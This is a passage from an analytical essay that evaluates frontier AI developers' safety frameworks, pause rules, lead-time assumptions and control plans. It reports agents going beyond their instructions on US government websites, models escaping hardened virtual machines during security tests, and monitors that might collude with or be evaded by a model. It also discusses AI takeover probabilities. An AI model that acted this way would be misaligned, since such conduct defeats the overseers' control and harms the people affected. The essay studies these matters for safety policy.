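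OpenAI has two possible defenses. It could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, so the halt did not apply, and that it had given Astra the extra protection required for a model forecast to reach that level. Or it could argue that it specified the stricter controls on the same day, so the halt ended as soon as it began. Both arguments are consistent with the rule's wording, so an outsider can't show that the company broke it. Someone who read "halt further development" literally would still have expected more of the development to stop.

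On September 1, OpenAI formally concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had built working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. For the previous 25 days, Astra had been a model that might be Critical, a status for which the framework has no clear response. The halt was written for a model that OpenAI had both declared Critical and found insufficiently protected, and OpenAI never publicly held such a model.

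Still, OpenAI did not use the vagueness of its threshold to delay. The framework refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led results that OpenAI published concern two, so the company could have asked for more evidence before accepting that the threshold applied. It also began restricting Astra while the evidence was preliminary. If it had waited for the formal finding, Astra would have spent more than three weeks in less secure environments.

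Much of what OpenAI did over the summer had no basis in the framework. It improvised the July shutdown, the two-week length of the pause, the order in which workloads could return and the hold on the largest run. These may all have been good decisions, but OpenAI never published what result would allow the largest run to restart, so readers could only wait for it to announce that the evidence was good enough.

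### How the holds ended

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place by then. If the hold began with the July 20 restrictions, it lasted about five and a half weeks. The company continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI stopped again four weeks later. On September 25, it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." That is a condition of a sort, but only OpenAI can tell when it is met. Because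 the incidents dated from the summer, they don't show whether the protections added in August had failed.

This pause lasted until October 23. OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier-model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much easier to check whether training is offline than whether OpenAI is confident, but OpenAI announced the offline condition when the pause was already ending.

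In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 18 the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it used the thresholds from April 2025, and no revised version appears to have come out by early December. So the company reached the Critical level without first making the update it had expected to make.

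### Would a branch written in advance have helped?

The July pause is evidence that a frightened company can stop without a written rule. The August events suggest that a company with such a rule may still not respond as the rule appears to require. It is hard to credit the framework even for the speed of the August response, because OpenAI had suffered a serious breach less than three weeks earlier and was already tightening its security.

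A better branch would probably have made the most difference before July. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capabilities in February 2026. If the framework had required the company to specify the Critical safeguards within three months of reaching High, and to have secure research environments ready before training anything stronger, OpenAI might have moved workloads into those environments with less delay, and Astra might never have run in weaker ones. Many of the workloads that stood idle in August were waiting for such environments. The framework comes close to this requirement for self-improvement, with an expectation of significant progress on the Critical safeguards by the time a model reaches High, but it has no similar expectation for cybersecurity.

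Safety drills might also have helped. The 2025 version gave them less priority because OpenAI wanted to concentrate on continuous testing of its safeguards. Such testing can reveal a weak safeguard, but a drill can also reveal that nobody knows which runs to stop, or that stopping them takes hours.

During the incident, a branch would have helped less. Suppose OpenAI had committed to this: "If a model leaves its test environment, every model of equal or greater cyber ability loses internet access within an hour, on the order of the head of security. If we can't tell which models are affected, all of them lose it. Access returns after an outside team has tried for two weeks to break out and failed." OpenAI's response in July started similarly, with a broad cutoff of code execution and internet tools, but the company restored them case by case. Under this commitment, the outside team's result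 would have decided when the restrictions lifted. The company might also have moved frontier training offline sooner than October. Some of the incidents on government sites may have happened before July 20, so it is impossible to say how many the rule would have prevented.

A branch can also be too rigid. If OpenAI had stopped every Astra workload in August, it would have stopped the tests of the new safeguards and the alignment research that it was trying to move first. A plan for a halt therefore needs a short list of permitted work, written before anyone has a project they want to exempt.

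### The rules OpenAI wrote afterward

OpenAI has since proposed more complete branches. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* lists the main rules. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a fresh security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company immediately starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

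The automatic pause applies when the people responsible don't respond, which is where the August alert rule was weakest. The vetoes change who decides, since the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive overrule everyone below the board. It isn't clear which rule would prevail in a dispute. OpenAI calls these measures initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

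One rule described in November is close to complete. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The trigger is a physical fact about the network, the response is immediate, and nobody has to decide under pressure. The rule still depends on monitoring detecting the connection, and an auditor would want to know who can restart the work.

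Branches for gradual changes are harder to write. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for Astra, a report published with the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring is one of the company's main safeguards for Astra, yet the Preparedness Framework sets no level at which a loss of monitorability would delay a release or stop training. OpenAI has since suggested that developers agree on shared thresholds and make monitorability the subject of the first safety check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass.

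## Stated assumptions about time

A developer's promise to respond to bad news is useful only if it has time to respond. If a secure research environment takes a year to build and the model that requires it is ready in six months, the company can keep its promise only by delaying the model by six months. Whether it will do so depends partly on how close its rivals are. An outsider judging whether a plan can work therefore needs estimates of how long the safeguards will take to build, when the model will be ready, and how close rivals are, but a developer may publish only one of these.

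### Three kinds of lead time

People use "lead time" for three different quantities. *Time to capability* is the calendar time left until AI reaches a stated level of ability. *Competitive lead* is how many months a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it could slow down before the rival passes it. *Preparation time* is how long a safeguard takes to build once work starts.

Suppose a developer announces that it expects AI to do most of its research in 12 months. It doesn't mention that its security team needs 18 months to isolate the research network, or that it is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Readers can't tell from the announcement that the safeguard will be six months late, or that using up the developer's whole lead would make up only four of those months.

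If T is the time to capability, L the competitive lead and P the preparation time, a developer acting alone can finish a safeguard in time, without letting a rival pass it, only if

P ≤ T + L.

In the example, P is 18 months and T + L is 16, so the company is two months short. It could start building sooner, persuade its rivals to slow down too, let one of them overtake it, or go ahead without the safeguard. If it published only its lead ("we could pause for four months without losing our lead"), readers would not know that four months was too little.

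The formula is a simplification, because the three quantities affect one another. Moving engineers from research to security may shorten the preparation and delay the capability. If a rival steals the model, the lead can disappear at once.

### What a three-month delay costs

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn imagines a company that will accept a delay of up to three months. That limit is the company's choice and is separate from its lead over competitors. A company that is only one month ahead might accept a three-month delay, and one that is a year ahead might refuse to wait a week.

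How far a company falls behind by pausing for three months depends on how fast AI is improving. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they grow about 1.8-fold in three months. Suppose two companies both have models with a 12-hour horizon, and one stops improving its models for three months. When it resumes, its rival's models can do tasks of about 21 hours. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, that figure would be about 16 hours.

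Safety staff get the same three months of work in both cases, but the company gives up more to provide them when progress is fast. A limit stated in months can therefore become harder to keep as AI progress speeds up.

The factor of 1.8 doesn't measure danger. A model that can do tasks 1.8 times as long may be no riskier, or it may have crossed a threshold somewhere between 12 and 21 hours. The figure also holds only if the trend continues and the pause stops all progress at the company.

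On the same trend, the length of the tasks models can do will double five times, a 32-fold increase, while a company builds a safeguard that takes 18 months. For the safeguard to be ready when models can do a month of human work (about 170 hours), the company has to start building it when they can do about five hours of work. At that point, the safeguard will look premature to anyone who judges by current models.

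### Clymer's playbook

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* appeared in January 2025, the same month as Hobbhahn's post. It is a playbook for an imagined responsible developer called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent AI systems, or people using them, from overpowering democratic governments. Clymer put his assumptions about time near the start:

- Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025.
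- AI will be able to automate AI R&D in three years at the latest.
- Vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year of that, through better software alone.

Clymer's plan runs until one of three end points. In the first, Magma hands its research to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its human staff. In the second, the leading developers agree on a long pause, for example of more than four months. If neither happens, Magma slows down alone and eventually lets others overtake it, which Clymer called "self-destruction."

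Clymer wanted Magma to improve its models about as fast as it could until AI made software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. His 5% limit on lost speed applies to this phase. Magma would spend most of its safety resources preparing for later dangers, mainly by warning people about them, getting ready to use AI for safety research and developing extreme security. After the threefold speedup, slowing down becomes more attractive.

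Clymer admitted that this sounds reckless. He argued that early models pose little extreme risk and that rivals would probably not slow down just because Magma did. He also argued that stronger models bring in money and influence, and that they make better research assistants and more convincing demonstrations of risk. He expected late months to be worth much more than early ones. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, the developer gets 80 months' worth of research.

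The main objection to scaling fast is that it shortens the time to capability. It may lengthen Magma's lead, but if rivals speed up in response, Magma loses that benefit too. Clymer listed increased competition as a drawback, along with damage to Magma's credibility when it warns others, but judged that both would be small at first.

The argument about late months is also weaker for some safeguards than for others. AI assistants might speed up testing a monitor tenfold, but they can't speed up a chip factory or a government agency nearly as much. Clymer himself wanted security features built into chips, protection for the hardware supply chain and early cooperation with government, all of which take a long time. He also warned that the political will to require extreme security might appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. For these safeguards, an early month may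 be worth more than a late one.

Clymer called the threefold threshold for switching fairly arbitrary and thought it might correspond to overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast as before. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast, the company has probably passed the point at which scaling at full speed should end, although at the low end of METR's range it would not have.

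Magma's next step depends on its competitive position. If a coordinated pause looks plausible, it should choose that. Otherwise, it should continue toward automated research if rivals are unlikely to get far ahead, and put its resources into safety if they are likely to. Clymer reasoned that a developer six months behind might have only a few months to influence the leader before the leader's AI improves beyond human control. He held the two rules about rivals only weakly.

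One reader had almost the opposite intuition about who should stop. The reader guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major players would listen if the leader shut down and warned that its AI had done something extremely dangerous. The reader thought those rivals would ignore a company that was already behind. Another reader replied that a company giving up the race should spend its remaining assets on safety instead of closing. That is close to what Clymer proposed, and it would be useful even if no rival took notice.

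### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, assumed that the time available depends on how much powerful people care about the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, including a Plan E that the title omits.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled rise in AI capability |
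| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested | Limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt judged the risk of an AI takeover to be 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Time alone doesn't explain the difference, because a world that can agree on Plan A would probably also handle many other decisions better. He concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, which makes AI companies' staff and leaders especially important.

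The plans in the table gain time in different ways. Plan A's ten years come from countries agreeing to postpone a capability, so nobody needs a lead. Plans B and C depend on a competitive lead, which a rival can shorten. Greenblatt did not expect Plan C to leave enough time for careful preparation, and he allowed for a "janky" handoff, in which the company entrusts further AI development to its AI systems before the arrangements are in order.

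A later account of Plan C, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and discusses when to use it. By default, the company keeps improving its models past the threefold speedup, while using them for safety research and guarding against sabotage. It pauses when the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. This follows Clymer's reasoning that stronger AI gets more safety work done in each month of a pause, but puts the pause even later. The company shouldn't use up the whole lead before the handoff, because the AI systems will need time afterward to proceed safely.

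The roadmap gives several reasons to slow earlier. A company might find that it can't control its models all the way to that point, or it might have enough of a lead to pause twice. Poor security could be another reason. If Chinese developers were advancing mainly by stealing American models and algorithms, an American company could slow down and lose almost none of its lead, because the thieves would slow down too. It also couldn't use much of its apparent lead for a long pause at the end, because a thief could take the finished model and continue.

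The roadmap treats an AI takeover as arguably the most likely result of Plan C, even with a responsible company in the lead. It also predicts that companies will in practice act much less reasonably and continue past the point where they ought to pause. This is a serious problem for any plan to race now and slow down later, since the plan depends on the company actually slowing down.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic assume

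In its April 2025 paper, Google DeepMind found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so it preferred safeguards that it could add quickly to its existing methods. It also assumed that gradual increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort would not suddenly make AI far more capable.

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens treats this as a bet that AI will improve at a fairly predictable pace. But ability can rise smoothly with research effort without rising at a predictable pace. Once AI systems supply the research effort, that effort can grow very quickly, and ability could double in weeks without any jump of the kind Google ruled out. Google could still learn from each model before building the next, but it might have only days to do so. An outsider can't tell from the 2030 date whether that would be enough, and would need to know how long each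 safeguard takes to prepare and how long Google could wait before a rival passed it.

Anthropic's policy depends more on what its rivals do. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Under the "competitor-contingent commitments" in Appendix A, Anthropic aims to follow those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

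The difference matters most for automated research. Anthropic thinks that, at that threshold, the industry as a whole would probably need security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Its unconditional plan is only to complete its ambitious security projects, and it does not promise to reach that level by then.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing alone. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

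This is a good argument against a long pause but not against a short one. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for three months without being overtaken by one with weaker protections. If it is two weeks ahead, it could lose the lead by pausing that long. The introduction to the policy makes the argument without giving a number of months, so readers can't tell how long Anthropic thinks it could pause alone without losing its lead.

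Any estimate of Anthropic's lead is uncertain because competitors keep their best models private, and if Anthropic published an exact figure, a rival that learned it was only a month behind might try harder to catch up. Anthropic could still give its estimate to outside evaluators in confidence, with a range and the evidence behind it.

The condition about other developers' behavior is hard to check for the same reason. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it wanted participation from the leading labs and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Without a way to show this, such a condition could remain unmet even if every company were careful, because none would be confident that the others were.

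### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also outlined legislation to slow development.

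One of his proposals would require a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily experiment with a 14-day wait for each of its models that advances the frontier.

A 60-day wait doesn't delay AI by 60 days per generation, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the actual effect. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

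| Estimated delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI R&D (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates agree well, but both come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't confirm each other independently. Lifland gives medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he made the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only significantly stronger models might achieve less.

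Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, did a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. This assumes no progress happens during the waits, so it probably overstates the delay for six generations. Häggström considered even 84 days woefully inadequate.

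Gould and Bostock compared the 126 days with a target from Amodei's September essay, where he argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. By that figure, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. The other measures might add more, and the agency might extend the wait, but the proposal's initial figure is far below the target. Lifland still found the waiting period promising and recommended making it longer.

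He also estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A developer that promises "three months' delay" therefore needs to specify what it will delay. It could lose its lead if it stopped all capabilities research for three months, but could fall behind very little if it only held off on new training runs.

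If a law made every American developer wait, none would lose ground to another, and the main limit on waiting would be their lead over Chinese developers. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Häggström objected that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will too, and argued that a company on course for catastrophe should delay unconditionally.

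Lifland disagreed with Amodei about how long preparation would take. He doubted that researchers, even with AI's help, were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thought making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If preparation takes only a year or two, as Amodei's target suggests, a slowdown within the United States is much more likely to be enough.

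### Scheduling backwards from early 2027

Anthropic has published enough dates for outsiders to compare the deadline for one of its safeguards with when it thinks a capability could arrive. It thinks automated research is plausible from early 2027, but its main security goal is due on July 1 that year. The goal is to make a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list.

If "early 2027" means January to March, the security goal is due three to six months after the capability could first arrive. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in that time. Anthropic could close the gap by finishing sooner or by holding the capability back. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, which is far too short, and even the proposed 60 to 90 days would provide only about two months. To wait the full three to six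 months alone and stay in front, Anthropic would need a lead at least that long. Only some companies in Greenblatt's Plan C would have one.

Isolated networks would take longer. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. Two years from then is May 2028, more than a year after early 2027. If the work takes two years, Anthropic would have had to start by January 2025 to finish by January 2027.

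There may be less reason for that doubt now, because by October Anthropic had finished its prototypes and started using some of the necessary controls. But running a finished model on an isolated network, which the company plans to do soon, is easier than moving a whole research operation onto one, and Anthropic hasn't published a new estimate for moving its research.

If the early date proves right and Anthropic neither slows down nor finishes ahead of schedule, its models will be automating research while part of its main security goal is incomplete. The company seems to have allowed for this, because this goal isn't among its examples of those it expects to have met by then. If METR's Ajeya Cotra is right that Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration" by the autumn of 2026, that period has already begun and would last at least eight months.

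When Anthropic says automated research could arrive "as soon as" early 2027, it is giving the early end of a range, and it may think a later date more likely. Its security will start improving before July 1 rather than all at once on that date. The most important items on the list could be finished by January, and the last few could be minor. Isolated networks are only one way to protect a model, so doubts about them don't show that Anthropic will lack good security.

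The dates don't show whether Anthropic would let its models take over most of its research before the security work is done. Anthropic could clarify this by naming the security improvements it requires and committing not to let the models take over until those improvements are in place.

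## How whole documents fared

None of the main safety documents that developers published in 2025 and 2026 meets all five criteria, and most were not intended to. A research agenda or a statement of principles need not serve as a schedule. But a developer that expects AGI within a few years needs a schedule somewhere, so it matters whether its other documents contain what these leave out.

### Google DeepMind's research agenda

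The longest of these documents is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind's safety team published in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute put it at about 80,000 words, roughly eight times the length of Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety framework. In a post the year before, the team admitted that its research bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk."

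The paper covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. It focuses on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Google proposes two lines of defense against misalignment.

The first is to train a model that pursues the aims its developers intend:

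1. Developers need a reliable way to judge the model's answers. Once a model is more capable than the people checking it, they may miss a subtle flaw, so Google wants AI to help with the checking. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers while a person acts as judge.
2. Developers use these judgments to train the model.
3. They look for situations in which the trained model still behaves badly and train it on those as well.

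The second line of defense is AI control, which limits the damage if the first line fails. The developer restricts the model's access and logs what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks the model's outputs and passes the most suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more. Google warns against carelessly using a monitor's verdicts in training, because the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

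Google would then combine the evidence into a safety case. The paper describes four kinds of argument that a model is not dangerously misaligned.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | May soon stop applying as models improve |
| Supervision | People would notice harmful behavior and stop it in time | AI monitors might collude with the model |
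| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended aim, so the model pursues it | The model may meet situations unlike those in training |
| Understanding | Researchers understand the model well enough to certify it | Far beyond current science |

These four arguments could be the basis of a good conditional branch. If Google can no longer show that a model is incapable of severe harm, it needs one of the other arguments or has to restrict the model. But the paper's overview of the arguments doesn't specify who would decide that the first one had failed, or what Google would do if none of the others was ready. Google does include a simple branch for misuse, under which it needs to strengthen the safeguards if its own testers can get a model to do something harmful.

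The paper discusses timing more openly than most of the other documents. Google considers powerful AI plausible by 2030 and warns that automated research could leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react, in which case AI might have to do more of the safety work. It also suggests using forecasts to decide when to prepare safeguards against misuse. However, 2030 is the only date among the paper's main assumptions, and its detailed table of contents has no section on staff, budgets or deadlines.

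Google calls the paper a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution," so these gaps are not flaws in the paper. According to the paper, Google puts its approach to misuse into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework.

### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) is a much shorter statement of philosophy. The Future of Life Institute lists the document's five principles: embracing uncertainty, defense in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. OpenAI connects each one to work it already does.

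Such principles can help a company choose between research projects, but it is hard to imagine an event that would show OpenAI had broken one. "Methods that scale" means looking for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. OpenAI could follow this principle with two researchers or two hundred. The Institute's summary contains no owners, deadlines, budgets or triggers.

OpenAI also says it used to see AGI as a single moment of transformation and now sees it as the result of continuous progress. That assumption affects how it works, because a company that expects gradual change can hope to learn from each release. But a reader can't tell from this assumption, or from Google's similar one, how much time either company expects to have. OpenAI's more specific commitments are in its Preparedness Framework.

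### Anthropic's policy of May 2025

AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025). The three frameworks share a basic structure and mainly cover biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

Anthropic's policy at the time was unusually specific about when the company would carry out a full assessment. It would do so when a model's gains on tests related to the main risks were equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. The second trigger is useful because a model can become more dangerous without anyone training a new one.

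Unlike OpenAI's framework, the policy also had a rule for unclear evidence. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed that threshold, so an inconclusive test could not justify carrying on. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. An auditor could begin to check that figure, although "related" is vague enough to allow a generous count.

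Anthropic had not defined its next tier of safeguards, although it had described abilities that would require them, including a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It had also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without comparable protection. By October 2025, all three companies had a similar clause, but only OpenAI had promised to announce when it used its clause.

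### Google DeepMind's framework becomes vaguer about who decides

Google DeepMind updated its framework in September 2025 and again in April 2026. The latest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page, 3.1, is more detailed than earlier versions in some ways and less concrete in others.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a tier of earlier warning levels for some risks. It also raises the recommended security for several dangerous abilities, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but its new governance section thin.

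Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization," but does not say who has which. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review a decision, while the current one refers only to "the appropriate governance function."

Some of the thresholds are vaguer too. According to AISafety.info, a model would reach the cyber threshold in the February 2025 version if it cut the cost of a major attack more than tenfold. The current threshold is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, so people would have to agree on what "sufficient" means before they could judge whether a model had reached it.

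Google has also dropped its commitment to stop, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of each version. In 2024, Google wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold if it could not prepare adequate safeguards. In February 2025 it changed "would" to "may," and the two versions since then have no such commitment.

The current framework still requires someone at Google to find the remaining risk acceptable before a model with a dangerous ability goes to outside users or into high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research. To continue developing such a model, Google only has to protect the model's weights adequately, and it can do this by matching the security of other models with similar abilities. Google could therefore follow its own rule with poor security if its rivals' security were also poor.

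Google's plan is also weak on timing. Google sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the dangerous level to give itself time to prepare a response. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from dangerous, Google may respond by raising the threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ignoring the alert. Google also writes that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the dangerous level, which would be too late for any safeguard that takes a year to build.

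Google recommends security in line with level 4 on RAND's scale for a model that can do the work of any Google AI research team at about the same cost. It stresses that the whole industry has to adopt this level and doesn't promise to do so alone. The framework adds a formal process for the paper's ideas but not the missing dates, budget or forecast.

### Meta and the meaning of "Stop"

Meta also replaced its 2025 framework, which used the label "Stop" for models at its Critical threshold and "Do not release" for those at its High threshold. In the April 2026 version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the labels are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations." Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* presents the new version as more rigorous, while the Future of Life Institute treats the change as the loss of Meta's only firm commitment to halt.

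Meta's rule is stricter than its softer new labels suggest. If continued work on a model could contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will continue only once it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level. Read literally, this requires a longer halt than OpenAI's rule for Critical models, under which the company need only specify the safeguards before resuming work.

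Meta states the rule in two ways, and a company under pressure could choose the easier wording. Meta's table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels," which could be a lower standard. The extra security for Critical models applies only as far as it is technically feasible and "commercially practicable."

Meta is clearer than Google about who does what. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards, and the Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out. The Chief AI Officer must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power, though Meta specifies no amounts. It is also slightly unclear whether the director can approve a release alone, because one passage of the framework allows either official to decide and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

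Meta added loss of control as a risk in the new version and defined it in terms of the failure of two safeguards, the ability to judge a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterward. This definition is practical because people can test whether the safeguards work without first agreeing on how an AI takeover would happen. On timelines, Meta only notes that experts disagree about how AI will develop and when.

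### xAI's precise but weak limits

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows how little protection a number may provide. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two of its conditions for deploying a model. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the dishonesty rate has to be below 1 in 2. On requests that the model is supposed to refuse, it may answer fewer than 1 in 20.

Anyone with the test results can check these limits, so they are more concrete than Google's "sufficient uplift." But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the first one, which xAI uses to judge the danger of losing control of a model. The result is weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its developer when the stakes were high.

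The precise wording did help critics. When xAI released a model for writing code, it said the MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. Critics pointed out that the rule has no exception for coding models. Under a vaguer rule, xAI could have made the same decision without appearing to depart from its policy.

xAI also missed a date. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, the company planned to publish an updated version within three months, but it took six. Its August framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI (2025) "may utilize," which commits it to less than "will" would. The Future of Life Institute found no defined decision-maker in the framework, and its summary mentions no budget or forecast. It does note a promise to shut a system down fully until xAI has a more targeted response, but its reviewers found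 no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

The Institute's 2026 assessment used the August 2025 text, although xAI (2025) had published a successor on December 31 that still contained the words "may utilize." A further version, xAI (2026), dated June 30, draws on the European code and adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. It came out after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence.

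### Are these documents plans at all?

AISafety.info notes that the companies do not call their frameworks plans. It describes OpenAI's as "more of a spec plus tests than a plan for safe AI." For example, the safeguard called "robustness" means that users can't get harmful help because the model resists their attempts, which describes a desired result but not how to achieve it.

This criticism is fair, but a developer can be concrete about a result without revealing its method, as the invented monitoring plan does with its 95% target. OpenAI's description of robustness has no such target, and adding one would help outsiders more than describing the method.

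The comparison also contrasts the risk estimates of the companies' leaders. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, while Altman put the chance of doom at 2%, though they may not have meant the same outcome. Still, the companies have similar frameworks, so readers might wonder how much either leader expects his company's to reduce the danger.

### The Future of Life Institute's test

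In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported "no public-facing quantitative safety plan" at any of the eight companies it reviewed. It counted a plan as quantitative if the plan put bounds on the risk that control or alignment would fail. In the July 2025 edition of its review, it had looked for a strategy that included the company's own estimate of how likely the strategy was to succeed.

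The Institute's test is close to Hobbhahn's request for a stated level of accepted risk, but it is much narrower than the five criteria. A plan with an owner, a deadline and a budget for every safeguard would still fail if it gave no probability of losing control. A company could supply that number by publishing only the sentence "We think our approach has a 90% chance of success", without saying what it was going to do. xAI's limits don't count either, because a score on a test of honesty is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

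The December report also looked for non-quantitative strategies. It found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring control or alignment of AGI, although all three regularly updated their research and planning. It found no existential safety strategy at Meta or xAI, only signs that they had begun to engage with the subject. It found no public strategy at the three Chinese companies, though one of them, Z.ai, said it was developing one.

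The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and reached much the same conclusions. It again found no explicit control strategy at the three leaders and no quantitative safety plan at any company. Z.ai now reported having an unpublished strategy, but the Institute mostly assesses what companies disclose.

### Why a concrete plan could still get a bad grade

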